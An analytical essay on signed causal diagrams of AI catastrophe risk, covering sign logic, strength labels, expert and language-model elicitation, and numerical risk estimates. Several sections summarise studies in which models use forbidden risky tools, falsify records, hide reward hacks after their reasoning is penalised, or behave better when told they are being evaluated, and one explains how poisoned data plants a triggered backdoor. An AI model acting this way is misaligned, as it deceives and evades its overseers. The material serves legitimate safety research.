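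The same problem arises for competence. A society that manages the transition wisely will presumably regulate how companies use AI, so competence affects uses, and the sign rules then make its effect on catastrophe unclear. Wise regulation of uses should reduce the danger, but the signs can't establish this because the diagram doesn't show which uses a competent society would encourage. Separate variables for dangerous and protective uses would restore the minus sign on competence.

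A more charitable reading of the missing arrows is that the signs in the first column hold only while all the other factors stay fixed. On this reading, more capable AI makes catastrophe more likely, given the same uses, owners and level of competence. Adding arrows between the factors cannot affect that claim, because holding the other factors fixed blocks every route through them. The claim is sensible, but a funder or a government wants to know the effect of a policy to slow down capabilities, and such a policy would not hold the other factors fixed.

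If the diagram included all the plausible arrows, some would probably form loops. For example, companies deploy AI more widely when it is more capable, and the revenue pays for more capable AI. A modeller would then have to unroll the diagram over time. The current layout of factors, scenarios and outcomes avoids loops and is much easier to read, but it leaves out interactions that are central to much of the AI policy debate.

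### What the scores add

The site also gives arrows an impact score between 0 and 100. The scores line up with the strength labels:

| Label | Scores |
|---|---|
| Weak | 25 to 45 |
| Medium | 45 to 70 |
| Strong | 75 to 90 |

The arrows are labelled strong, medium or weak, and none scores below an arrow with a weaker label. The labels therefore fit a single set of cut-offs for the whole graph, as enhanced networks require. Many risk diagrams do not meet this requirement.

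It is less clear what the scores measure, but they can't be changes in probability. Four arrows into takeover have a definite sign. If each factor is either low or high, and even the weakest of these arrows changes the chance of takeover by 25 percentage points whatever the other factors are, then moving all four factors from their safest to their most dangerous setting adds at least 4 × 25 = 100 points. That is possible only if takeover goes from impossible to certain. If any of the four arrows scores more than 25, the total exceeds 100 points, which is impossible. The data file also includes misuse as a fifth cause, which raises the minimum to 125 points.

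So the scores must be something else, most likely ratings of relative importance. Claude may have guessed them, as it did many of the wiki's figures. As importance ratings, an 80 and a 40 would mean that one factor matters more than the other for the same scenario, but not necessarily twice as much. We also don't know whether an 80 on an arrow into takeover is the same size as an 80 on an arrow into lock-in, so the labels cannot safely be combined along paths that run through different scenarios.

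Even on the most generous assumption, that all the scores share one scale, the labels don't determine the sign of either ambiguous effect on catastrophe. The label on a mixed arrow gives the size of the effect but not its sign. As an invented example, suppose the arrow from ownership to takeover scored 60, the arrow from takeover to catastrophe scored 80, and the scores were percentages to be multiplied. The path could change the chance of catastrophe by anything from −48 to +48 points. A second path with a definite sign would determine the sign of the total effect if it were sure to contribute more than 48 points. Neither AI ownership nor AI uses has a path that is sure to outweigh its mixed one.

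Calling the mixed arrow "strong" makes the sign of the net effect harder to determine, because it widens the range that another path would have to outweigh. If the mixed arrow were weak, its path could contribute at most 0.45 × 0.90, or about 41 points in either direction. A path of two strong arrows would outweigh it, since that path would contribute at least 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 points.

Labels are more useful for the conflict that the extra arrow created. If the direct arrow from capabilities to takeover is strong and the new arrow from capabilities to competence is weak, the direct effect is larger, so the net effect of capabilities on takeover remains positive. This holds for any cut-off between weak and strong, provided all arrows use the same one. If the new arrow is also strong, the labels don't determine the sign of the net effect. Two people who disagree about whether capable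 AI would make society wiser could therefore ask whether the arrow is weak instead of whether it exists, which is a smaller and perhaps easier question.

None of this ranks the factors for a funder. The model has no arrows from money, laws or research projects to the root factors, so it omits the part of the calculation that a funder controls.

### What other AI risk diagrams put on their arrows

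Some older AI risk models use diagrams from engineering. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree, which starts from a catastrophe and works back to the events that could produce it. Where several arrows meet, a gate shows how the events combine. An AND gate means all of them must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

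An AND or OR gate gives more information than a plus sign. Making an event below either gate more likely never makes the event above it less likely, so every arrow in such a tree is positive. The gate also gives information about the size of the effect. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events: someone builds a dangerous system, containment fails, and nobody stops the system in time. If their probabilities are 50, 20 and 10 percent (again invented), the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent. Halving any one of them halves that chance to 0.5 percent. The same proportion holds for any three probabilities, so even if nobody knows what they are, a policy that halves the first reduces the risk exactly as much as one that halves the third.

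Plus signs alone can't support that comparison, and it doesn't hold under an OR gate, where halving the most likely cause reduces the risk most. The AI Transition Model doesn't specify which kind of gate applies. Takeover might need both misalignment *and* high capabilities, which seems right, or either might be enough. Eliminating misalignment prevents takeover however capable AI becomes if both are necessary, but not if either is enough. The signs are the same in both cases. Adding gates to the diagram would require thinking about each scenario but no estimates, and readers would probably learn more from the gates than from the impact scores.

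A fault tree with only AND and OR gates has no natural place for a factor that helps in one way and hurts in another. Barrett and Baum also used an influence diagram to show how interventions affect the events in their fault tree.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) went further and added probabilities, gathered from experts and published arguments, to its diagrams. Its nodes are mostly disputed claims, such as whether AI progress will be sudden, and a user can change the probability of one claim to see how the chance of catastrophe changes. Such a model always gives a direction and a size, but its answers are only as good as its many inputs, some of which are guesses about unprecedented events. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis in philosophy and economics, Meyer (2025) proposes using frontier AI systems to scale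 up this kind of work, with Bayesian networks that give the chance of an outcome conditional on a policy.

Other recent work follows individual chains of events. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method used in industries such as nuclear power. Assessors trace pathways from features of a particular AI system, such as its capabilities, to harm in society, then estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. Such a pathway covers much less than the AI Transition Model, whose twelve boxes are meant to cover the whole future. But each step is an event that either happens or does not, so the problem of factors with no clear direction of increase rarely arises, and a critic can dispute one step without taking a view on civilization's competence.

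## Experiments that test the sign of a single arrow in AI safety

A plus on an arrow means that the effect is never negative, whatever values the other parents take. One sound counterexample therefore refutes the plus, but no number of confirmations can prove it. For example, if 26 percent of a large population of AI models responded to some change in the opposite direction, a random sample of ten would still include none of those models about one time in twenty. Testing ten models in one setting also covers only one combination of the other parents' values.

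Sound counterexamples are also hard to get. The experimenter has to change the cause and nothing else, and the effect has to go the wrong way by more than chance would explain. A result of zero isn't enough, because a plus sign allows for no effect. A single reversal among many comparisons isn't enough either. If a cause has no effect and a researcher runs 40 comparisons with 95 percent intervals, on average one interval will lie entirely on the wrong side of zero. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore record, for each comparison, which way the difference points, whether repeated runs agree, and whether the interval excludes zero.

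### A sign that held: closing the permitted route

In one experiment, seven open-weight models received simulated tasks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each task came with a normal tool and a risky tool that the prompt warned against. In one condition the normal tool made the model wait and then worked on a retry, and in the other it failed permanently. Most people would put a plus on the arrow from "the permitted route is closed" to "the model uses the risky tool", and the results support that sign. With about 100 attempts per condition, use of the risky tool was higher under permanent failure in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and task and lower in none. About half of the intervals for the difference lay entirely above zero.

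The arrow can keep its plus sign, but the context needs to be stated. Once the normal tool had failed permanently, the models could only use the risky tool or leave the task unfinished. A model that could hand the problem to a person might behave differently. In three of the cybersecurity combinations, the models also often used the risky tool without trying the normal one first, so much of the risky tool's use there had some cause other than the normal tool's failure.

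### Pressure: ten models, one market

The positive sign of the arrow from pressure to harmful conduct looked just as well supported. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) found that models chose harmful tools far more often under time limits, scarce resources and similar pressures. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models invest in internet memes in a simulated market. All ten picked harmful memes more often when their survival in the market depended on hitting a financial target, with an average rise of 14.8 percentage points. If pressure had no effect, all ten would move in the same direction only about one time in 500.

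Qi and colleagues adapted several of these pressures and found effects in mixed directions. The first two rows below come from a task in which models filled in records from given facts and sometimes falsified them. The last two come from the task with the risky tool.

| Pressure | Misconduct rose | No change | Misconduct fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated incentive | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| Stated goal | 16 | 10 | 9 |
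| Eight task pressures, normal tool delayed | 22 | 131 | 15 |
| Eight task pressures, normal tool failed | 28 | 97 | 43 |

The last two rows are weak evidence, since each comparison has at most six attempts per side. The first row is stronger evidence, because five of its 35 intervals lay entirely below zero and chance alone would produce about one. A stated incentive seems to have made some models more honest in some scenarios.

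"Pressure" is therefore too broad for a single sign. Sakib and colleagues report that most of the effect in their market came from the rule eliminating unsuccessful agents, rather than from the reward or the threatening language. A modeller could split the node in two, keeping a plus for the threat of elimination, which one market supports so far, and giving stated incentives a "?".

The effect of one adverse condition may also depend on how many others are present. *Workerville* (2026) compares organisational conditions across six models. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all nine paired comparisons, by 21.4 to 47.5 points. But when the experimenters combined adverse conditions, adding the third one lowered the rate. If that drop is real, the third condition has a mixed arrow, despite the consistent increases in the paired comparisons.

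### Clean training data and hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data, and a developer might hope to weaken the poison by adding clean examples. In earlier studies, clean data weakened the poison, made no difference, or confined its effect to prompts with the trigger, so a minus sign on the arrow from clean data to the backdoor seemed reasonable.

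In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the sign is positive. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture used German in its answers to 72 percent of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

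Training equally long on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so extra training doesn't explain the result. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the rate back to zero, so the type of clean data matters. Removing the names from the prompts also brought the rate back to zero.

Their explanation is that the poisoned data always combine the task (continuing numbers) with the trigger (the name), so training can attribute the German to either and favours the task. Clean examples show the same task without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the trait that carries over to ordinary conversations mentioning the trigger is

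*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)),

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3 percent without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching examples raises it to 76 percent, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3.

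A second experiment is closer to a real safety problem. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under a system prompt that asked it to. Developers use such prompts so that the model links the bad behaviour to the request and behaves well without the request. After training on 970 poisoned examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of unrelated questions asked under that prompt. The rate rose to 15.7 percent when clean examples replaced four-fifths of the poisoned ones. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's.

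This swap changed two variables at once by removing poison and adding clean data. If poison never reduced misalignment and clean data never increased it, the swap could not have raised the rate. Unless the rise was chance, at least one of those signs must be wrong. The German experiment suggests it is the sign on clean data. The figures are averages over three runs, each taken at the point in training where misalignment peaked.

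The modeller should redraw the arrow by splitting the outcome into behaviour on ordinary prompts and behaviour on prompts with the trigger. The arrow to behaviour on triggered prompts gets a plus only if the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger. Even then, the plus can fail. Adding more clean data lowered the rate again when an average training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example.

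### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to check for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. One might expect a penalty on reasoning that reveals a hack to reduce hacking.

A safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), estimates what happens when training acts directly on the written reasoning, as such a penalty does. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage. The main comparison is between the start and the end of one small training run that was not part of any production model:

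- Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61 percent less frequent.
- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

The last figure is a share of hacks, not of all solutions. If the number of hacks rose in line with the solution features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. By this rough estimate, openly discussed hacks fell by about a tenth, much less than the 61 percent drop in hacking terms.

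Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the reasoning from the training process. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports a minus on the arrow from the penalty to *mentioning* hacks. The increase in hacking itself may have happened because training rewards shortcuts that work, and it might have been even larger without the penalty. The increase therefore neither supports nor refutes a minus on the arrow from the penalty to *committing* hacks.

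The result does justify splitting "reward hacking" into hacks committed and hacks mentioned. The penalty reduces mentions, so it would look successful to someone who counted only those. But mentioning a hack makes detection more likely, and detection reduces harm. The path from the penalty through mentions and detection to harm therefore has the sign − × + × − = +, so the penalty increases harm along this path. If the penalty also deters some hacks, a second path reduces harm, and the sign of the net effect is "?".

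### Group chats, critique and safety leads

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that letting AI agents on a team talk and check each other's work makes the result safer, or at least no less safe. A manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked the team to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. The experimenters ran each set-up about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

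The team scored 59 points lower than a single agent on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. A group chat helped somewhat on two models, but neither the chat nor several forms of mutual review reliably closed the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped more, though its effect was uneven on two models. The most reliable set-up combined a safety lead with a written safety specification.

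These results are consistent with a plus on the arrow from chat or review to safety, because "did not reliably help" could mean a small benefit or none, and a plus allows both. But they are evidence against a developer relying on review to close the gap.

The study also suggests how to redraw the arrows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole system, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. The researchers then estimated how much of each improvement remained after adjusting for those three behaviours:

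| Change to the team | Gain in safety score, in points | Gain after adjustment, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The gain from the chat was not statistically significant. Most of the lead's effect disappears after the adjustment, so the lead seems to work by making someone responsible for the whole system. The document's effect barely changes, and the researchers infer that the document makes agents more cautious in their separate parts. The diagram would have two positive paths to safety, one through responsibility and one through caution. These separate paths are tentative, because the annotating model had access to each run's outcome and the three behaviours were not assigned at random.

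Higher safety scores also came with higher costs. The experiment deliberately set safety against low cost, since software that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis but also treats patients who don't have it. The safety lead therefore has a plus arrow to safety and probably another to cost, so these signs alone don't show that a hospital should want one.

In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the Mythos Preview team scored only 3 points lower than a single agent. The effect had the same sign as in the sepsis task but was smaller, so a "strong" label based on the sepsis task would have been wrong here. The sign can also change between settings. *Worse Together* (2026) compares separate agents for each user with a single coordinator in four environments. Separate agents often did worse, but which setup did better depended on the model, the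 environment and the intervention.

### From small experiments to broad factors

Clarke's backdoor appeared in models with about four and eight billion parameters, far smaller than the systems that diagrams of AI catastrophe are meant to describe. It still refutes the claim that clean data never strengthen a backdoor. A modeller can keep the minus sign for frontier systems by making the sign depend on model size, but then has to explain why it would be negative in larger models. Confirming a sign on small models is less useful, because the sign may reverse in larger ones.

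These experiments all test links between what a developer does and how a model behaves, upstream of arrows such as the one from misalignment to takeover in the AI Transition Model. A narrow result may not hold for a broad factor. For example, diluting poisoned data can worsen one component of "misalignment potential" while improving others, so the sign for the whole factor depends on how the modeller combines them.

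Laboratory conditions may affect the sign. When Qi and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated, the average share of falsified records in one version of the task fell from 32.4 to 25.4 percent, though most of the decreases varied between repeats. A model's belief about whether it is being watched may therefore be another parent of its behaviour, and a single experiment usually covers only a small part of that parent's range.

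In a single training run, a difference between the start and the end can come from anything that changed along the way. A developer could test whether penalising reasoning increases hacking by training several copies of the same model with the penalty and several without it, then counting hacks by inspecting the solutions rather than the reasoning. Published cases can't be used to estimate how often the signs in risk diagrams are wrong, because surprising reversals attract more attention than confirmations. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to choose the arrows before seeing any results, for instance by drawing ten at random from a published diagram.

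## How reliably people and language models supply signs, strengths and numbers

Most arrows in a diagram of AI catastrophe are not based on experiments, so their signs come from judgment. A panel of experts may supply them, or a language model may read a report and draw the graph. Signed models are appealing partly because experts seem more likely to agree on a direction than on a number. There is little direct evidence that they do, but there is good evidence that readers interpret words such as "likely" differently.

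### How far experts agree on direction

According to Renooij and colleagues, experts need considerably less effort to give signs than to give probabilities, and obtaining probabilities is a major bottleneck in building a network. They take the claim about effort from earlier work and don't measure it. The obvious test of reliability would be to ask one group of experts for a sign, a label and a probability for each arrow, and compare how much the experts disagree on each. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

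Such a test would need care, because people can easily agree on signs by chance. If two experts each marked a random 90 percent of the arrows plus and the rest minus, they would still agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of them. In a diagram with mostly plus signs, a high rate of agreement therefore means little unless the experts also mark the same arrows minus.

Agreement on signs doesn't ensure agreement on a policy either, as the two numerical versions of the running example showed. Experts who disagree about a sign can still favor the same policy. Suppose restricting the release of model weights lowers misuse risk by 5 percentage points. One expert thinks it also raises the risk from concentrated control over AI by 1 point, and another thinks it lowers that risk by 1 point. Both should conclude that restriction helps.

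### What readers understand by "likely"

Psychologists have studied words for probability for more than half a century, usually by showing people a word and asking for a number. According to several reviews summarised in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, each person uses these words fairly consistently, but people differ a good deal from one another. For example, one person may use "likely" for any chance above 50 percent, and another only for chances above 75 percent.

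Differences of this size grow when an argument has several steps. Suppose six things must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, and each is "likely" given the ones before it. The first person's threshold gives a chance of 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent, and the second person's gives 0.75⁶, or 18 percent, so they could endorse the same argument and still differ elevenfold about the risk.

Official scales don't fully remove the problem, because they differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, in which "likely" means 66 to 90 percent at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66 to 100 percent at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60 to 90 percent at NATO. Readers also depart from whichever scale applies. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* cites studies in which readers' interpretations of different terms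 overlapped heavily and sometimes reversed the intended order. People also take words for high probabilities to mean lower numbers than intended, and words for low probabilities to mean higher ones.

The second error is more worrying for rare catastrophes. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10 percent risk on average. An engineer who calls a failure rare may mean a one-in-a-million chance.

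Printing the numerical range next to a probability word helps people interpret it as intended a lot more reliably. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" deteriorate. Participants gave the range of probabilities they thought the writer meant. Each answer's score was its overlap with the official range, divided by the total span of the two ranges. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent. An answer of 1 to 15 percent overlaps it by 10 points out of a total span of 19, so it scores 53 percent.

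The average score was 32 percent with words alone and 66 percent with the official range in brackets after the word. Neither a link to a table of definitions nor a box that appeared under the mouse pointer substantially improved scores, perhaps because people rarely use such aids. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier study of climate reports in which participants opened the linked table only about one time in eight.

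A modeller who defines "strong" in a legend should therefore expect most readers to ignore the definition. Writing "strong, at least 30 points" on the arrow would probably work better. None of this research concerns arrows, though, and "strong" is arguably harder to interpret than "likely" because it describes how two probabilities differ, which readers may take as a difference in points or as a ratio. For example, a cause that raises a risk from 0.1 to 1 percent multiplies it by ten but adds less than one percentage point.

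Language models interpret probability words much as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven probability words, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people but gave somewhat higher numbers for most of them. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. In a second test, models converted a number into a word and later converted that word back into a number. Most models returned a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance.

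*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) tested what numbers people and language models give to uncertainty words in sentences about somebody else's belief, such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today". According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, models gave the same word a higher number when they treated the statement as true, and this bias was much larger than in people. A language model that converts experts' words into probabilities might therefore assign too low a probability to an expert's "likely" when it treats the claim as implausible, which could well happen with claims about AI catastrophe.

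### Language models that draw the diagram

Specialists in system dynamics, a field that simulates systems with feedback, have tested whether language models can turn text into signed diagrams. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) used 24 short descriptions of imaginary worlds. Each sentence had a form such as "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are", with nonsense nouns for X and Y so that a language model could not rely on what it already knew. A language model passed only if it found every arrow, got every sign right and added nothing that the text did not state.

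Eleven models, most of them now superseded, passed 141 of the 264 attempts. Of the 123 failures, 60 involved only wrong signs and two involved only missing arrows. The clearest case was GPT-4o, which found every arrow but failed 14 tests, always by putting a minus where the text described two things falling together. For example, "The less oversight there is, the fewer failures come to light" needs a plus because both variables move in the same direction, but the words "less" and "fewer" suggest a minus. Schoenberg and colleagues note that students often make the same mistake. One wrong sign reverses the sign of every path that runs through that arrow.

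Newer models have mostly solved this task. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, report results from May 2026 on a larger set of tests. Besides translating sentences, a model has to add links to an existing diagram without damaging it, and to draw the mechanisms that experts consider essential in a real situation. For the last task it reads a short background text that doesn't spell out the links, and it fails if it omits a required arrow or gives one the wrong sign. Four of the models scored as follows:

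| Model | Stated links translated (of 24) | Links added to a diagram (of 8) | Experts' mechanisms reproduced (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 5 | 1 |

The last column is the relevant one for AI risk, where no text states every link, but it rests on three tests. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran the same tests on other models, and two of those models passed two of the three. Leitch warns that a single test changes a score by 33 percentage points. There are too few scores to rank models or predict how later ones will do, but they suggest that copying signs from a text is much easier than supplying them.

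Leitch also describes errors that checking only the signs would miss. When extending a diagram, models running on a user's own computer often dropped existing arrows and invented new ones to close feedback loops that the text only implied. Both errors can undermine a conclusion about a policy. For example, if a dropped arrow was part of the only negative path, the policy's effect comes out as "+" when it should be "?".

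Some systems extract strengths as well. In *The Agentic Leash* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reads a text and checks every pair of variables for a verb that connects them. The verb determines both the sign and a numerical weight. From one paragraph about misinformation, the model drew five variables and six arrows, while a person drew four variables and five arrows. The text allows both diagrams. The weights are less reliable, because a verb shows how forcefully the author wrote. "Devastates" would presumably get a larger weight than "reduces", even if the author had measured neither effect.

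Even a perfect extraction only reproduces the opinions in the text. If a hundred essays repeat one influential argument, the diagrams drawn from them represent one expert judgment, not a hundred. A language model that supplies signs from memory has the same problem, since it learned them from such essays. A sensible use of language models is to draft a diagram with a supporting quotation for each arrow, which a person can then check.

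### Putting numbers on AI risk

MTAIR, the modelling project described earlier, made the most developed attempt to attach probabilities to an AI risk diagram. Its first stage was a map of disputed claims, in which an arrow means that information about one claim should change one's estimate of another. Some arrows are also causal, but a user can't assume that all are, and so can't treat every change to a claim as an intervention.

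In 2023, members of the project built a numerical model in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating such diagrams. They started from a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe into six claims. The claims are roughly that people will be able to build AI systems capable of strategic planning, that they will have strong incentives to do so, that making such systems safe will be hard, that some unsafe systems will cause enormous damage, that this will end in a takeover, and that the takeover will be an existential catastrophe. The user gives each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and the model multiplies the six probabilities.

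Carlsmith's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe came to about 5 percent. Reviewers of his report gave their own estimates for its six steps, and these varied widely. A curve fitted to them implies that half of such experts would put the chance of catastrophe below 1 percent and a tenth would put it above 15 percent. A few reviewers declined to answer in this form because they didn't accept the six steps.

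Some of the spread comes from the wording. At a workshop on the model, participants took the third claim to mean that at least one dangerous system would exist, which leaves open whether well-behaved systems would also exist and help with defence. Someone who imagines such defenders will give a lower probability for the next step than someone who doesn't, even if they agree about everything else. Several participants wanted to split the claim in two. The ambiguity would not have shown up in a signed diagram, which would just have a plus on that arrow.

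When the modellers replaced Carlsmith's six probabilities with wide ranges around them, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent. The median can fall this way even when the average risk, which is what counts for a decision, stays the same, so the drop doesn't show that being less sure makes the world safer. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires two events, each with a probability of 50 percent, so the risk is 25 percent. Now suppose instead that each probability is either 10 or 90 percent, with equal odds and independently of the other. The risk is then 1, 9, 9 or 81 percent. The median has dropped to 9 percent, but the average is still 25 percent.

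The framing can reverse the effect. If *avoiding* catastrophe requires two such events, the risk with fixed probabilities is 75 percent, and spreading out the probabilities raises the median to 91 percent while the average stays at 75. A reader who sees only the median could mistake either result for evidence about AI.

Forecasters have also tried shorter questions. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of Meyer's thesis, describes an exercise by McCaslin and colleagues (2024) in which experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 17 percent, then said how particular events would change that estimate. It would rise to 23.4 percent if there were a warning event involving a power-seeking AI system by 2050, and fall to 10.5 percent if there were not. Such an event would be evidence about the risk, as a barometer reading is evidence about the weather, so preventing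 it would not lower the risk to 10.5 percent.

All these exercises assume that somebody has listed what can go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can do this for AI, and they propose building the list in rounds. One group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and a decision-maker combines the results before the next round. They base this on a US programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta, specified down to the street corner, the radioactive material and the wind.

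That precedent covers only half of the proposal, because the insurers estimate losses but not probabilities. *Dark Speculation* presents a design and a mathematical model, but no estimates from underwriters. Even without probabilities, the scenarios could help people who draw signed diagrams, since a detailed story may reveal a path that nobody had drawn.

### The dispute over false precision

Many organisations prefer words because using numbers can give the impression of knowledge that nobody has. Wintle and colleagues list this among the usual reasons, along with the fear of creating an "illusion of rigor". The Analytica model, for example, displays its reviewers' median estimate as 9.15 percent, though no reviewer could defend the two decimal places. The worry is more justified for AI than for most subjects, because nobody can check the estimates against past catastrophes and competent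 people's estimates differ by a factor of fifteen or more. Carpenter and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible outcomes.

Part of this objection is to precision, but a numerical answer can be imprecise. "Somewhere between 1 and 20 percent" is very imprecise, yet it is clearer than "unlikely" because a critic can tell which results would contradict it.

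A sign-only model may also contain judgments about strength, though less visibly. Someone who sees two opposing paths and still recommends restricting model weights has decided that one path is stronger, whether or not they say so. Marking an arrow as plus despite a known exception treats the exception as negligible. Leaving an arrow out sets its effect to exactly zero, a more precise figure than any expert would give.

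This reply is a valid objection to drawing a policy conclusion from a diagram that doesn't support one, but not to reporting the "?" and stopping there. It also doesn't show that experts' numbers are accurate, since stating a guess explicitly doesn't make it more accurate. But a government that has to decide can't stop at "?", because doing nothing is also a choice. It can rely less on guesses by asking for only as much numerical information as the decision needs.

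### The smallest useful question

In the running example, misuse and concentrated control each carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, which leaves an 81 percent chance of avoiding both. Suppose experts accept that restriction would cut the misuse risk to 5 percent, and write *c* for the risk from concentration afterwards. Restriction lowers the total risk if

0.95 × (1 − *c*) > 0.81, which means *c* < 1 − 0.81/0.95 ≈ 14.7 percent.

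Experts only have to say whether restriction would push the risk from concentration above 14.7 percent, not estimate *c* itself. An expert who thinks the figure is 11 percent and one who thinks it is 14 percent can both answer no. If the true value is close to 14.7 percent, a wrong answer also does less harm, because the policy then changes the total risk only slightly in either direction.

The line depends on the starting risk from concentration, about which experts may disagree widely. But the *increase* that restriction can afford hardly moves:

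| Risk from concentration today | Break-even risk after restriction | Affordable increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.2% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 14.7% | 4.7 |
| 30% | 33.7% | 3.7 |

Experts whose starting estimates differ by a factor of fifteen therefore have to decide almost the same thing, whether restriction would add more than about 4 or 5 points. The calculation still assumes that the two risks are independent, the two catastrophes are equally bad, and restriction has no other important effects.

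Intervals fit into the same step. If experts agree only that restriction would bring the misuse risk to somewhere between 4 and 7 percent, the line becomes a band. At 4 percent the break-even value is 1 − 0.81/0.96 = 15.6 percent, and at 7 percent it is 1 − 0.81/0.93 = 12.9. Three invented answers about the risk from concentration then lead to different results:

| Expert's range for concentration | Conclusion about restriction |
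|---|---|
| 10 to 12% | lowers total risk |
| 11 to 14% | undecided |
| 16 to 20% | raises total risk |

For the second expert, restriction helps even at the top of the range, 14 percent, if it brings the misuse risk below 5.8 percent. The next study should therefore address only whether restriction lowers the risk that far.

Renooij and colleagues suggest collecting signs before numbers and using the signs to constrain the probabilities. In the example, the minus on the arrow from restriction to misuse means that restriction leaves the misuse risk between 0 and 10 percent. Even if that risk fell to 0, the break-even value for concentration would be only 19 percent. Anyone who expects a higher value can therefore reject restriction without estimating how well it prevents misuse.

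The plus on the arrow from restriction to concentration likewise means *c* can't be lower than today's 10 percent. If an expert who accepted that plus now gives a range of 8 to 13 percent, the two answers conflict. Either the bottom of the range is a slip, or the expert believes restriction might reduce concentration, in which case the arrow should be marked as mixed. The modeller should ask the expert which it is rather than just trim the range, because the sign may be wrong.

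The same check works on a full probability table. Suppose the diagram has plus arrows to catastrophe from "misuse is widespread" and "control is concentrated". An expert then has to give four probabilities of catastrophe, for neither condition, misuse alone, concentrated control alone, and both. The signs require the first to be the lowest and the last to be the highest. Only two of the 24 possible orderings of four different numbers satisfy both signs. If the expert answers 1, 10, 8 and 7 percent, the last figure is too low, because adding concentrated control to widespread misuse appears to make catastrophe less likely. It would have to be at least 10 percent, unless the expert can explain how concentrated control protects against misuse.
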